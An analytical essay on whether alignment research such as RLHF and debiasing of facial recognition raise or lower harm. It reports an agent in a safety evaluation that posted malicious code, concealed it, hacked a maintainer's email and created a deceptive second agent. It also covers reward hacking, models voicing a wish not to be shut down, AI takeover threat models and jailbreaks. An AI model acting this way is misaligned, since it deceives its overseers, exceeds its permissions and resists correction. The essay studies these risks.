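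Alignment training makes a model easier to use by getting it to answer the question and stopping it from insulting the person who asked. Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, recalls in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that users, governments and the media overwhelmingly saw ChatGPT's politeness as a major improvement.

ChatGPT became one of the most rapidly adopted consumer products in history, and its success attracted attention and investment in larger models. Nielsen thinks this success helped start a race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Critics add that the attention was itself harmful because it drew in giants such as Google and Microsoft, which a government would find harder to restrain than a few small laboratories. The claim that they would be harder to restrain is doubtful, since big companies sometimes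 welcome regulation that their smaller rivals can't afford.

RLHF works as long as the people comparing two answers can tell which is better, and critics expect that to fail once a system understands its task much better than they do. In Field (2026), *'Sock puppets'*, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, likens supervising such a system to asking a five-year-old to supervise an extremely tough adult. RLHF also rewards whatever the raters approve of, whether or not it is true. OpenAI once trained a model to write text that scored as positive, and it steered every prompt towards a wedding party because those scored best. This fooled nobody, but a more capable system might find ways of scoring well that its graders can't see through.

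Christiano described a more worrying case at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. During a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainers got in its way, the agent hid what it had done and hacked a maintainer's email. It also created a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. The evaluators caught it, but this is only somewhat reassuring because they were already looking for problems.

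If all these steps are right, alignment work hastens the arrival of systems on which its methods will fail, and so increases the danger without any gain in safety.

The commercial steps are easier to accept. Christiano thinks RLHF mattered much less to them than critics suppose (the size of the effect is a separate dispute), and he says it doesn't seem to add the abilities that make a model dangerous. But he agrees that it makes models more useful, and useful models attract money. The technical step is a forecast that RLHF will fail on superintelligence. Without that forecast, the argument becomes a weaker one about a trade-off, because companies would be getting a solution along with the danger. Even if the forecast is right, the conclusion doesn't immediately follow, because a method that fails on superintelligence may still lead researchers to one that works. Most of Christiano's defence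 argues that RLHF is such a method.

### Nielsen's case against alignment as the goal

Nielsen reaches a similar conclusion without the technical step. He thinks that alignment research can make the world more dangerous even if it succeeds.

Nielsen worries that there may be a "recipe for ruin", an inexpensive and easily made technology that could kill most of humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a broader version of this idea the vulnerable world hypothesis. Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. An aligned system would refuse. But armed forces, open-source programmers and people who dislike any limit on the truth will want systems that answer freely, and they can use the same training techniques to build them. Removing the refusals from an existing model is also cheap. Nielsen cites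 work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain an openly available model so that it gave far more help with pandemic agents.

Nielsen thinks unrestricted systems will always be easier to build than aligned ones. Understanding the world as deeply as possible is a simple goal, and people can test a system's understanding against reality. Guardrails require agreement on which truths to withhold, but people disagree about that. He concludes that the power these systems confer matters more than who or what controls them.

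Nielsen calls alignment "market-supplied safety". Companies pay for it because customers want products that do as they are told, and as the companies grow they pay for more. Nobody makes much money from preventing the spread of dangerous technologies or from designing institutions that could govern them, so too few people work on these problems. He therefore asks researchers to consider whether their work makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society. Prison abolitionists similarly ask whether a proposed police reform leaves the police with more money and equipment.

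In a postscript, Nielsen compares alignment to a swimmer's arm strength. Strong arms help, but a swimmer who trains nothing else will be slow. He also claims, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong, that much of the alignment staff at OpenAI and Anthropic has raised the chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster.

The claim that the market supplies alignment anyway weakens this accusation. If a company would otherwise hire someone else, a researcher who takes the job does little to make AI safer, but also little to speed it up. Nielsen's advice to work on something fewer people are doing still holds, because the researcher's time is better spent where nobody would replace them. His accusation applies best to people who did alignment work before companies wanted it, such as Christiano in 2017.

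Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's, raised a different objection. He argued that if a single superintelligence will end up dominating the world, almost everything depends on whether it is aligned. Nielsen answered that alignment would still be only one of the things needed, and that plenty of people were already working on it. He also thinks the focus on alignment has probably brought superintelligence closer while making it less likely that only one would dominate, though he admits the matter is very complicated.

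Other readers have pointed out that a rogue AI wouldn't need a recipe for ruin. If ordinary robots and software came to run the world's infrastructure, they could act together to cut people off from food and power. Nielsen does count rogue AI among the dangers, but this scenario restores much of alignment's importance, since losing control of these systems would be enough to cause a catastrophe without any new weapon.

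### Hidden symptoms and false assurance

RLHF trains a model to stop giving answers that look bad, but whatever produced those answers may remain in the model. Esvelt's cheap retraining suggests that at least the dangerous knowledge often does. Critics fear that once the bad answers stop, companies will assume the problem is solved and won't address its cause.

Christiano replies that researchers can and do still train models without RLHF. They can also deliberately produce the problem by training a model with weak judges, then having stronger judges check for misbehaviour the weak judges missed. He also doubts that visible faults push anyone towards deep solutions. He expects that without RLHF, companies would have tried many other patches first.

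The first reply works for researchers inside a company, who have access to the untrained model. Outsiders often see only the finished product, and Nielsen complains that external testers get limited access and want to stay on good terms with the company that grants it. The point about patches is harder to answer. When auditors showed that gender classifiers failed on darker-skinned women, the companies reduced the error rates, but few people in the industry asked whether software should be guessing anyone's gender.

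A model that behaves well can also reassure people who ought to stay worried. Hinton warned in Toronto that getting a system to produce answers people like is different from ensuring that it pursues the goals they intended. Specialists still disagree about how much to infer from good behavior. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who agreed on more than he had expected. One of their main remaining disagreements was over how well future AI systems would treat people, and how much it matters that present ones mostly seem nice. Reassured companies might also take bigger risks, a form of risk compensation.

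Critics saw another kind of false assurance in OpenAI's early alignment plan. The company proposed to use RLHF and related methods to build AI assistants that would do alignment research better than people could. They objected that such an assistant would also be good at making models more capable, and that competition would push companies to use it for that. A well-meaning researcher could then defend each advance as a way to get a better assistant.

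Some critics think that RLHF makes the model itself more dangerous. They say that training for reward turns a model that imitates many kinds of writer into one that behaves more like a single agent with goals. Anthropic researchers found that larger models trained with RLHF more often expressed a wish not to be shut down. But they found much the same in large models without RLHF, so size may explain it. Christiano thinks RLHF is probably no more dangerous than equally useful alternatives, though he says he is uncertain.

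### A good name for the laboratories

The complaint about reputation became the most public part of the dispute in November 2026. Just before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026). Its signatories wrote that Anthropic warns that people could lose control of self-improving AI, and that such AI could put too much power in a few hands, "yet races to build it first". They accused the company of using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They concluded that it is "not a safe AI company".

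The signatories were a rare coalition, as the Center for AI Safety said in its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). They included the heads of PauseAI and ControlAI, which campaign against the race to superintelligence. Guillaume Verdon also signed. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, associates him with effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants technology to advance faster. Another signatory, Geoffrey Irving, had led the OpenAI team that first applied RLHF to language models.

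People who want AI stopped and people who want it sped up can agree that Anthropic doesn't deserve special trust, even though they disagree about what it should do. So the statement is relevant to the charge that safety work improves companies' reputations. It has little bearing on whether alignment research sped up AI, which it doesn't mention, and Irving's signature doesn't imply a judgment of RLHF.

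Critics from AI ethics had made a similar charge for nearly the opposite reason. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that Anthropic had marketed itself with a "veneer of safety" while paying too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to present harms, including ordinary chatbot errors. Following her advice would mean doing more to fix AI systems, whereas PauseAI wanted companies to stop building them.

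A good reputation can do harm even when a company partly deserves it, because it attracts careful people to a race they might otherwise have opposed. Fortune (2026) reported the resignation of a researcher who wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first". He said they believe no rival will act as responsibly as they will. If rivals are going ahead regardless, it may be better to have a cautious company in front. But every company can make this argument, and each advance by one gives the others a reason to hurry. Anthropic's reputation may also be declining among the people who know it best. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

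The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose president also signed the statement, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. In *The Problem*, MIRI calls human extinction the default outcome if they don't, and says its research leaders would put the chance above 90% without an aggressive response soon. If the risk is that high, stopping matters far more than which alignment method is chosen. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that too much regulation would do very little harm compared with too little, though she gives no odds. She also thinks a halt would be unlikely to last extremely long, because people wouldn't forget about something so valuable.

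MIRI and Grace want openly imposed limits on development, whereas a boycott of alignment research would slow development indirectly by leaving models less useful. Christiano's defence is mostly an argument against such a boycott.

### Christiano's reasons for building it

Christiano had thought since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people, perhaps with help from AI, judge a system's actions, and to train the system towards the actions those people judged best. He expected the basic version to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well only until it was powerful enough to stop doing so. But most of the researchers he spoke to before 2017 dismissed the idea because they thought human judgements were too expensive, so they had no interest in the deeper difficulties. He worked on RLHF to remove that objection.

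He argues that fields usually advance by solving real problems one at a time. If nobody has built RLHF or seen it fail, few researchers will listen to someone who says it would fail in some subtle way. Building it also lets people observe what goes wrong instead of guessing.

This is a good reason to do the work at some point, but it is less clear that it was a reason to do it so early. The follow-up research worked poorly on GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, and seems to have begun working only on later models. Christiano had expected interesting results from models about a hundred times smaller than the research turned out to need. He concedes that researchers could have worked on methods suited to small models in the meantime and waited for someone else to do RLHF. He finds this the most compelling argument against the claim that his work made much difference.

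Christiano's next reason is that more ambitious proposals use the same parts as RLHF. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants trained on human feedback help people judge harder tasks. Both, like RLHF, involve learning a reward from a judge whose time is expensive. He considered both plausible ways to align systems somewhat more capable than people.

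That benefit exists only if the proposals work. Christiano accepts that if the whole approach were impractical, critics would have a powerful argument against RLHF, mainly because most of its benefits wouldn't be real. He and MIRI disagree about whether the approach is practical. Christiano thinks that most of the predicted failures arise only beyond human level, and nobody knows how far beyond. In 2023 he considered it an open empirical question whether a trained system would learn to deceive its trainers despite simple precautions. He thought the arguments could make that outcome plausible but couldn't justify 90% confidence rather than 50%.

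Christiano also values the engineering experience. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, often dismisses alignment plans as too complicated to work in practice. Christiano thinks this judgement reflects Yudkowsky's limited experience of getting such things to work. In his view, engineers can build complicated systems in small steps, but an alignment movement that avoided everything useful would never learn to do so.

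The skill transfers to products just as easily. Christiano's team refined its language-model work until it seemed ready for production, and some members then began applying it to OpenAI's products. Dario Amodei, the manager who had persuaded Christiano to use real human feedback instead of a simulation, now runs Anthropic. Christiano thinks the big argument against his record is that safety-minded people helped train language models at all, regardless of what RLHF added. By conceding this, he gives critics more to object to, including the engineering experience that he counts as a benefit.

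### Overhangs and painful taxes

Christiano argues, against people who would rather have kept models hard to use, that the delay wouldn't last. When a model is hard to use, people underestimate what it can do, and progress jumps when they find out. This unused potential is called an overhang. Low spending can also create an overhang, because companies that spend less on training now have more room to increase spending suddenly later. Christiano would therefore much rather the training runs that produce transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion. He estimates that such effects cancel most of the benefit of the delay.

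He also assumes that most effective safety work will happen when systems are close to being dangerous, because only then can researchers study the failures they fear. In a hypothetical case, keeping models clumsy delays early progress by twelve months, and faster progress later makes up nine of those months. Dangerous systems then arrive three months later than they would have. Alignment researchers may still be worse off, because the extra year comes when models are too weak for them to learn much, and the nine lost months come when they could have learned a lot.

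The calculation changes if governments use the time to prepare regulation. Drafting a law and staffing a regulator take years whichever models exist, so early months are about as useful to a legislature as late ones. A law can also prevent the rush if it caps the size of training runs before the overhang is released, because companies then can't spend their way back to where they would have been. The overhang argument fails while the cap holds, but a sudden repeal would bring the problem back, with better chips and more money available.

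But governments have to know that they need the time, and keeping models clumsy hides their abilities from legislators as well as customers. Christiano notes that little was going on in 2018 that extra time would have helped, and he thinks waking the public up earlier may even have been good. Eight years later, Patel raised a version of the same worry in the subtitle of his broadcast with Kokotajlo and Erdil, "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake". So the overhang argument works fairly well against researchers who would quietly refuse to make models useful, but less well against Grace or MIRI, because people who campaign for a legal halt explain the danger while asking for time to deal with it.

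Delaying AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want reminds Christiano of lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones. That might suit someone who only wants lower taxes, but it would probably backfire for someone who wants taxes to do less harm to society. If tax returns took twice as long to fill in and voters responded by cutting taxes by a tenth, people would save a little money but lose many hours to paperwork.

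The comparison is useful because critics can't answer it without saying what they want to reduce. If it is the everyday harm done by badly behaved models, keeping models badly behaved is absurd. But most of these critics want to prevent a catastrophe that depends on how powerful the systems become. That puts them closer to the person who wants lower taxes, for whom Christiano allows that the tactic might make sense. The burden on the public also differs, because people can stop using a clumsy chatbot but have to keep paying taxes.

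Facial recognition fits his comparison better. If an activist opposes debiasing so that police software stays discredited, innocent people suffer from its errors in the meantime. Someone like Robert Dillon, who was arrested after a false match, could not opt out.

### Christiano's warning in 2026

Christiano began his first Toronto lecture by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he meant AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at roughly even if development continues as fast as possible. A week later, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than 1%.

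None of this shows that Christiano's defence of RLHF was wrong, because the danger could be as high as he forecasts whether RLHF raised it, lowered it or barely affected it. He also hasn't changed his mind about what the danger is. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

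The warning does partly weaken his defence. In 2023 he thought that RLHF had moved researchers a step closer to the kind of solution he expected to work. According to Patel's summary, he now thinks that no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will work out the answer themselves while rapidly improving. In Toronto he and Hinton called RLHF a temporary band-aid and not a cure. He had never claimed it was a cure, but the case for early work depends partly on what it leads to, and after nine years it hasn't led to a method he trusts. A shorter timetable also makes any time lost because of the work more valuable.

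Christiano himself now wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft, which he thinks would take at least some months and possibly six to twelve (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen, and he admitted that few people share his view.

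This looks like the kind of slowdown Christiano argued against in 2023, and it would build up some overhang, since companies could keep buying chips while their algorithms didn't improve. But it would come late, when by his reasoning time is most valuable, and it wouldn't require anyone to keep models bad at doing what people want. He also thinks companies can't safely put off the slowdown, because if they stopped only after building a much more powerful model, an adversary could steal it or the methods behind it and race ahead.

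## Whether the harm comes from errors or from the system working as intended

More accurate facial recognition software might have prevented Robert Dillon's arrest, but it would also find a protester in a crowd more reliably. Whether improving a system reduces harm therefore depends on how much of the harm comes from its mistakes rather than its correct results.

### A simple accounting

A formula makes this easier to see. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured these quantities for a real system:

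H = N(e·a + (1 − e)·b)

If the number of uses stays the same, reducing a system's errors lowers the total harm only when an average error does more harm than an average correct use, because each error fixed becomes a correct use.

Suppose an error does 10 units of harm, a correct use does 1, and people use the system 1,000 times. At an error rate of 10%, the 100 errors do 1,000 units of harm and the 900 correct uses do 900, for a total of 1,900. Cutting the error rate to 2% lowers the total to 1,180, but use would have to grow only about 1.6-fold to cancel that gain. If correct uses did no harm, the same cut in errors would lower the total from 1,000 to 200, and use would have to grow fivefold to cancel it.

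The table repeats the calculation for other values of b.

| Harm per correct use (b) | Total harm at 10% errors | Total harm at 2% errors | Growth in use that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 5-fold |
| 1 | 1,900 | 1,180 | 1.6-fold |
| 5 | 5,500 | 5,100 | 1.08-fold |
| 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 | no gain to cancel |
| 20 | 19,000 | 19,800 | repair adds harm |

A reformist and an abolitionist can agree on a system's error rate and still disagree about whether to repair the system, because they assume different values of b. Whether people use a better system more is a separate question.

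The formula has no term for who bears the harm. Software that found wanted Black people more reliably than wanted white people could make no false matches and still lead to more arrests of one group. The formula also omits benefits. Making b negative would include them, but then finding a lost child would cancel out a stranger's months in jail, and the stranger has no reason to accept that trade-off. Averages are also a poor guide to rare catastrophes, since an irreversible disaster might not happen in the first million uses.

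The formula makes two further simplifications that matter for surveillance. It keeps b constant, but being recognised once at a railway station is a small intrusion, while being recognised on every street gives the authorities a record of a person's life. It also treats all errors alike, though a false match can put an innocent person in jail and a missed match may let a dissident get home safely. Correcting the missed match would do the dissident great harm.

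### What counts as an error

A system can do harm without making any error that its engineers would recognise. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that many approaches to AI safety confuse making a system safer with making it work better. AUC, the area under the curve, is a common measure of how well a model performs. The title echoes *Unsafe at any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on a car industry that blamed crashes on reckless drivers.

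Kroll and colleagues draw on studies of industrial disasters, many of which happened while every part was working as intended. At Chernobyl, the operators insisted they had followed the safety procedures, and investigators found no single broken component to blame. The reactor exploded because of how its parts interacted, after engineers made seemingly minor changes to the control rods and kept poor records of them. Boeing told regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX had performed well in a military tanker. The subsystem worked differently in the airliner, but Boeing did not tell pilots about important differences, and people died in a series of crashes.

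Their clearest example from AI is an American program that directed extra care to high-risk patients. It judged how ill patients were by the cost of their care. Black patients spend far less on health care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. More accurate cost figures would not have helped, because cost was the wrong thing to measure.

Something similar happened to Dillon. If the software's results are only leads, as the sheriff's office that runs it insists, then the software worked as intended, and the harm came from what people did with the face it returned. A laboratory testing that search would still count him as a false positive, but it would not count the arrest. So e is useful for judging harm only if it is the error rate of the whole process, including the officers. That rate can stay the same while a vendor's test score improves.

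Kroll and colleagues regard technical improvements as necessary for responsible design but insufficient for safety. They include alignment among the methods that improve a component, and they reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself because such questions draw attention away from real systems. That rejection goes further than their evidence supports. Many people in AI safety worry about a model that earns high scores from its reward model while doing something its developers never wanted, and such a model is also a component that meets its specification.

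Their disasters are also outcomes that nobody wanted, so they offer less guidance about a police force that gets the result it wanted.

### Surveillance that does its job

China provides the best evidence of such a result. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether local authorities buy facial recognition in response to political unrest, and whether it then reduces unrest. They used news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They compared these, by prefecture and quarter, with government purchasing records that included 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and facial recognition companies.

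When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varies), police purchases of facial recognition technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had been only slightly higher before the unrest, so the police were mostly reacting to it rather than preparing for it.

A booming city might have both more protests and more money for technology, so Beraja and colleagues also used the weather to estimate the effect of unrest on purchases. When people are protesting in several parts of China, local conditions such as thunder help determine where else a protest happens. Weather-driven unrest also led to more purchases, with a larger estimated effect of 0.35 to 0.38. That estimate is probably high, because the method divides the data at random and the median estimate across 100 divisions was 0.24.

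It is harder to tell whether the technology works, because police buy most of it where they expect unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore studied weather that usually goes with unrest, and found that it had less effect on unrest where the police already owned more facial recognition. A stock one standard deviation larger cut the effect by about a quarter, and a larger combined stock of facial recognition and high-resolution cameras cut it by half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. The latter result counts against the idea that well-run places simply have both newer technology and less unrest.

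This second finding is less secure than the first. In two of the four versions of the main test, the result was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than most researchers use. Unlike the weather, the police's earlier purchases weren't random. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

Still, this is good evidence that b can be large. The events they counted included demands for material aid and for changes of policy. An official who prevents such a demand regards the system as a success, but the people who wanted to make the demand have lost something important. That loss doesn't depend on a false match, so debiasing wouldn't reduce it.

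The study compares places with more and less of the technology, not accurate software with inaccurate software, so it can't show whether correcting errors makes repression more effective. If people stay at home because they believe the cameras know who they are, mediocre software might work almost as well as excellent software. Cameras alone didn't reduce unrest, which suggests that recognition adds something, but it could be adding fear as well as identifications.

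Government spending on repression also helped companies improve their products. Two years after a company won its first public security contract from a place with recent unrest, it had produced about ten more pieces of software than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. Some of these were for shops and other commercial customers, and the company became about three times as likely to start exporting. Critics of debiasing usually worry that better technology will lead to more surveillance, but in China the demand for surveillance was also improving the technology. A boycott by researchers elsewhere would hardly have reduced that spending.

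### A system with goals nobody chose

Many people in AI safety fear a different kind of harm. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that surpasses people at virtually every kind of intellectual work. If an AGI's goals differed from those its designers intended, it might try to take control of the world, because power, resources and freedom from interference help with nearly any goal.

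One objection is that extreme power may be little more useful than moderate power, and that a system might do better by working directly on its task. Another is that training might produce habits that apply in particular situations, with no overall goal that power would help achieve. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that more power keeps helping with goals that have no limit in time or space. They also expect any AGI to be able to plan, and therefore to notice that power is useful. They admit that this doesn't establish that a misaligned system would seize control, only that the possibility should be taken seriously.

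In the formula, such a takeover is an error with an enormous value of a, and alignment research tries to make it less likely. Hassein could object that a perfect facial recognition system would be the most dangerous kind, but someone who fears only an AI takeover can't say the same about a perfectly aligned system, because perfect alignment would remove that danger. The parallel between the two groups of critics is therefore weaker than it first appears.

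RLHF's critics think the method brings powerful systems sooner without making them less likely to take over. They object that it leaves the dangerous fault unfixed, so a method that fixed it would answer them. Hassein's objection would remain however accurate facial recognition became.

### Obedience to the wrong people

The parallel with facial recognition fully holds again if the fear is that AI will do what it is told. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that someone could use an aligned AGI to set up a dictatorship, but not a truly misaligned one, because it wouldn't reliably carry out the plan. They cite the philosopher Simon Friederich, who argues that people with a near-monopoly on aligned AGI might have far more power than any existing technology can give.

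Whether alignment lowers the total danger then depends on how the two risks compare. As an invented example, suppose that without alignment there is a 10% chance that AI seizes power for itself and a 1% chance that people use it to seize power, and that alignment cuts the chance of an AI takeover to 2%. If both outcomes are equally bad, alignment still lowers the total danger as long as the chance of a human takeover stays below 9%. If a human takeover is half as bad, alignment lowers the danger as long as that chance stays below 17%.

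People disagree about how bad a human takeover would be. Someone who expects a rogue AI to kill everybody will probably prefer almost any human dictator, because a dictator would want some people alive. But a dictatorship that faced no threat of an uprising could last a very long time.

Friederich's argument seems to make the danger part of the definition of alignment, because a fully aligned system does whatever its operators want, even if they want something terrible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the danger depends on whose goals the system is aligned with. If it served everyone whose interests count morally, there would be no excluded group for it to harm. The danger is greatest when it serves a small group, because it gives no weight to anyone else's interests.

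They are less hopeful about what happens in practice. Companies have a reason to align systems with the interests of paying users, and the methods can serve almost any purpose. Anthropic researchers admitted in 2022 that constitutional AI, a version of RLHF in which a model gives feedback based on written principles, makes it easier to train "pernicious systems". Even if a system were first trained to serve everyone's interests, its designers, or a government that controlled them, could use the same methods to give it new goals.

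Some safety measures increase the danger from a system that works as intended. Many researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or change its goals. This helps if the original goals were wrong, but it also lets a usurper change them. A highly capable system that firmly refused to serve a usurper would be safer in this respect, but much more dangerous if its own values were mistaken. An imperfectly aligned system could have both problems if it followed instructions well enough to be useful in a coup but didn't refuse reliably enough to prevent one.

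Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential alignment methods probably increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they call the matter necessarily speculative. Their evidence comes from present language models, and the systems they worry about don't exist yet. The concern about misusing alignment methods for censorship doesn't depend on predictions about future systems.

### The censor's use of alignment

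In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ball and Hackemann (2026) warn that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors. The methods that stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre. With reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), whoever chooses the raters can choose what the model learns to prefer. Methods based on written principles are even easier to redirect, because a company only has to change the principles and retrain the model.

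Most of their evidence comes from China, where rules introduced in August 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". Chinese companies use three kinds of control to comply:

- Before training, they filter out material that contains forbidden keywords. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has also developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training models.
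- During later training, they teach models what to refuse. The internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline to answer, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Party. It also requires 20,000 to 70,000 questions for testing whether the model's answers are "safe".
- Once a model is in use, they check its answers. *Financial Times* journalists saw an answer critical of Xi Jinping from a model called Yi-large turn into a refusal after it had appeared.

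Chinese chatbots such as DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot refuse to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Western models, which nobody meant to censor, also give more censored answers in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese text available for training has already passed through the state's controls.

Some of Ball and Hackemann's examples come from outside authoritarian states. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company's chatbot, and its political tone soon changed, apparently because of new standing instructions rather than new training. Some of the changes also led Grok to praise Hitler, so an owner who tries to impose his views on a model can cause ordinary errors as well.

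The Chinese evidence rests largely on press reports, and it shows that censors use these methods but not how much less effective censorship would be without them. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that a government can also ban a model, as China has done with Western ones. But a ban removes the whole product, while training a model to refuse lets the state block a few thousand subjects and keep a chatbot that is useful for everything else, which people are more likely to keep using.

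Censorship also shows that what counts as an error depends on who is judging. If a Chinese chatbot accurately describes the Tiananmen Square massacre, the regulator counts the answer as a failure even though the user got correct information. Research that makes refusals harder to get round would reduce the regulator's error rate. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think such research, which they call robustness, has no comparably direct path to a misuse catastrophe, because it makes a model's behaviour more stable without choosing the behaviour. That seems too generous where a censor has already chosen the behaviour. Ball and Hackemann describe an opposing, libertarian view that jailbreaks, the prompts that get round a model's restrictions, are a kind of "freedom insurance", like the software people use to evade internet blocks.

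Even so, Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop. They cite reported suicides linked to badly aligned chatbots, and they expect criminals and terrorists to make more use of models without safeguards. They also argue that mistakes will become more serious as AI acts with less supervision, and that secure alignment would be critical for AGI. Their own evidence supports another reason to continue, which is that keyword filters and lists of forbidden questions already work well enough for much of what China's censors want. If researchers stopped now, the censors could still use those tools, but everyone else would lose improvements that might have protected them.

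That argument is stronger against a complete halt than against caution about particular projects. A researcher could reasonably work on stopping a model from deceiving its users but decline to work on making its refusals impossible to evade.

### Seizing power with obedient machines

Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse an order. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a future in which researchers have solved alignment and AI reliably does what its operators want. Such AI could replace the people rulers depend on, and states might become more stable and totalitarian than any before them. The danger would resemble a takeover by misaligned AI in most respects, except that the AI would seize power for a small group of people instead of for itself.

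The Chinese police data contain a small hint of such replacement. Beraja and colleagues found that local forces hired fewer officers in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that a larger share of the new hires worked at desks. But the state still needed its police, because people had to interpret the software's results, and they could refuse.

People could use AI to seize power without any AI system malfunctioning, and the result might not look like a coup. In a 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, the researcher Rose Hadshar discussed a future in which American elections continue and voters grow rich. The candidate who offers the nicest handouts wins, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe.

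However, Hadshar's scenario requires more than wealthy people having good software. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly argues that concentrated power isn't necessarily catastrophic, and that anyone predicting a catastrophe should explain why the usual means of correction would fail. One partial explanation is that voters would be content. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* adds that people in authority might remove safeguards that became inconvenient. Neither explanation covers the case where several rival groups have equally good systems, so that none has the near-monopoly Friederich's argument assumes.

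Stead and Hobbs call the recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War a "warning shot" in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. The dispute is useful here mainly because it raises the question of who should be able to refuse particular uses of a powerful model. If only the government can decide how to use the model, a bad government has one less obstacle. But an unelected company that can veto a government's decisions also holds a great deal of power.

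The model itself might refuse to help. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models on 576 requests for help in shifting power. On average, the models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power without taking it from anyone, 14.5% of requests to take power away from others without gaining any, and 23.6% of requests to grab power from someone else. They refused 13.8% of requests to grab power from an individual and 41.3% of requests to grab it from a society.

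The models were more cautious when more people stood to lose, but they still gave some help with most attempts to take power from a whole society. This is less alarming than it sounds because the requests didn't specify any illegal or violent method, some were set in fiction, and Martorell and colleagues turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning. A model that helps someone plan a campaign against an established elite might still refuse to help with a coup. The differences between models are more worrying. Average refusal of power-shifting requests ranged from 1.0% to 35.1%, so a person who wanted help could go to the model that refused least.

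The models also did not clearly hold powerful people to a stricter standard. Martorell and colleagues found that whether the user was a newcomer or already dominant had no detectable effect on refusals for any one type of request, although refusals rose slightly with the user's power when they combined all three types. A good safeguard would treat the two users differently, because someone who already dominates a country is better placed to entrench themselves than a newcomer is to overthrow them.

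*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes the firmer standard of designing AI systems to follow the law no matter who gives the orders. Such a system would refuse to hack a rival's computers, and it might refuse to help a president ignore a court. Its obedience would then depend on something the operator doesn't control, at least in a country with independent courts. In China, the law requires chatbots to reflect socialist core values, so a law-abiding chatbot would have to censor its answers.

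## Whether a safer system is used more dangerously

The harm accounting above left open how much more people would use a system once it made fewer errors. Economists have argued about this question since the 1970s, mostly about cars. They call riskier behaviour in response to a safety improvement "risk compensation". It can offset some or all of the safety gain, or exceed it and leave people in more danger than before.

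### Drivers

The American economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in 1975, when he argued that drivers had largely offset recent improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. A driver who is less likely to die in a crash has less reason to slow down. Peltzman also found some evidence that part of the danger had moved from people in cars to pedestrians, who faced the faster driving without the protection of seat belts.

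The economist Philip Trammell (2024) writes in *Notes on risk compensation* that the evidence for risk compensation is especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. Racing drivers have unusually much to gain from taking risks, because a little more speed can win them the race, while it saves an ordinary driver only a minute or so.

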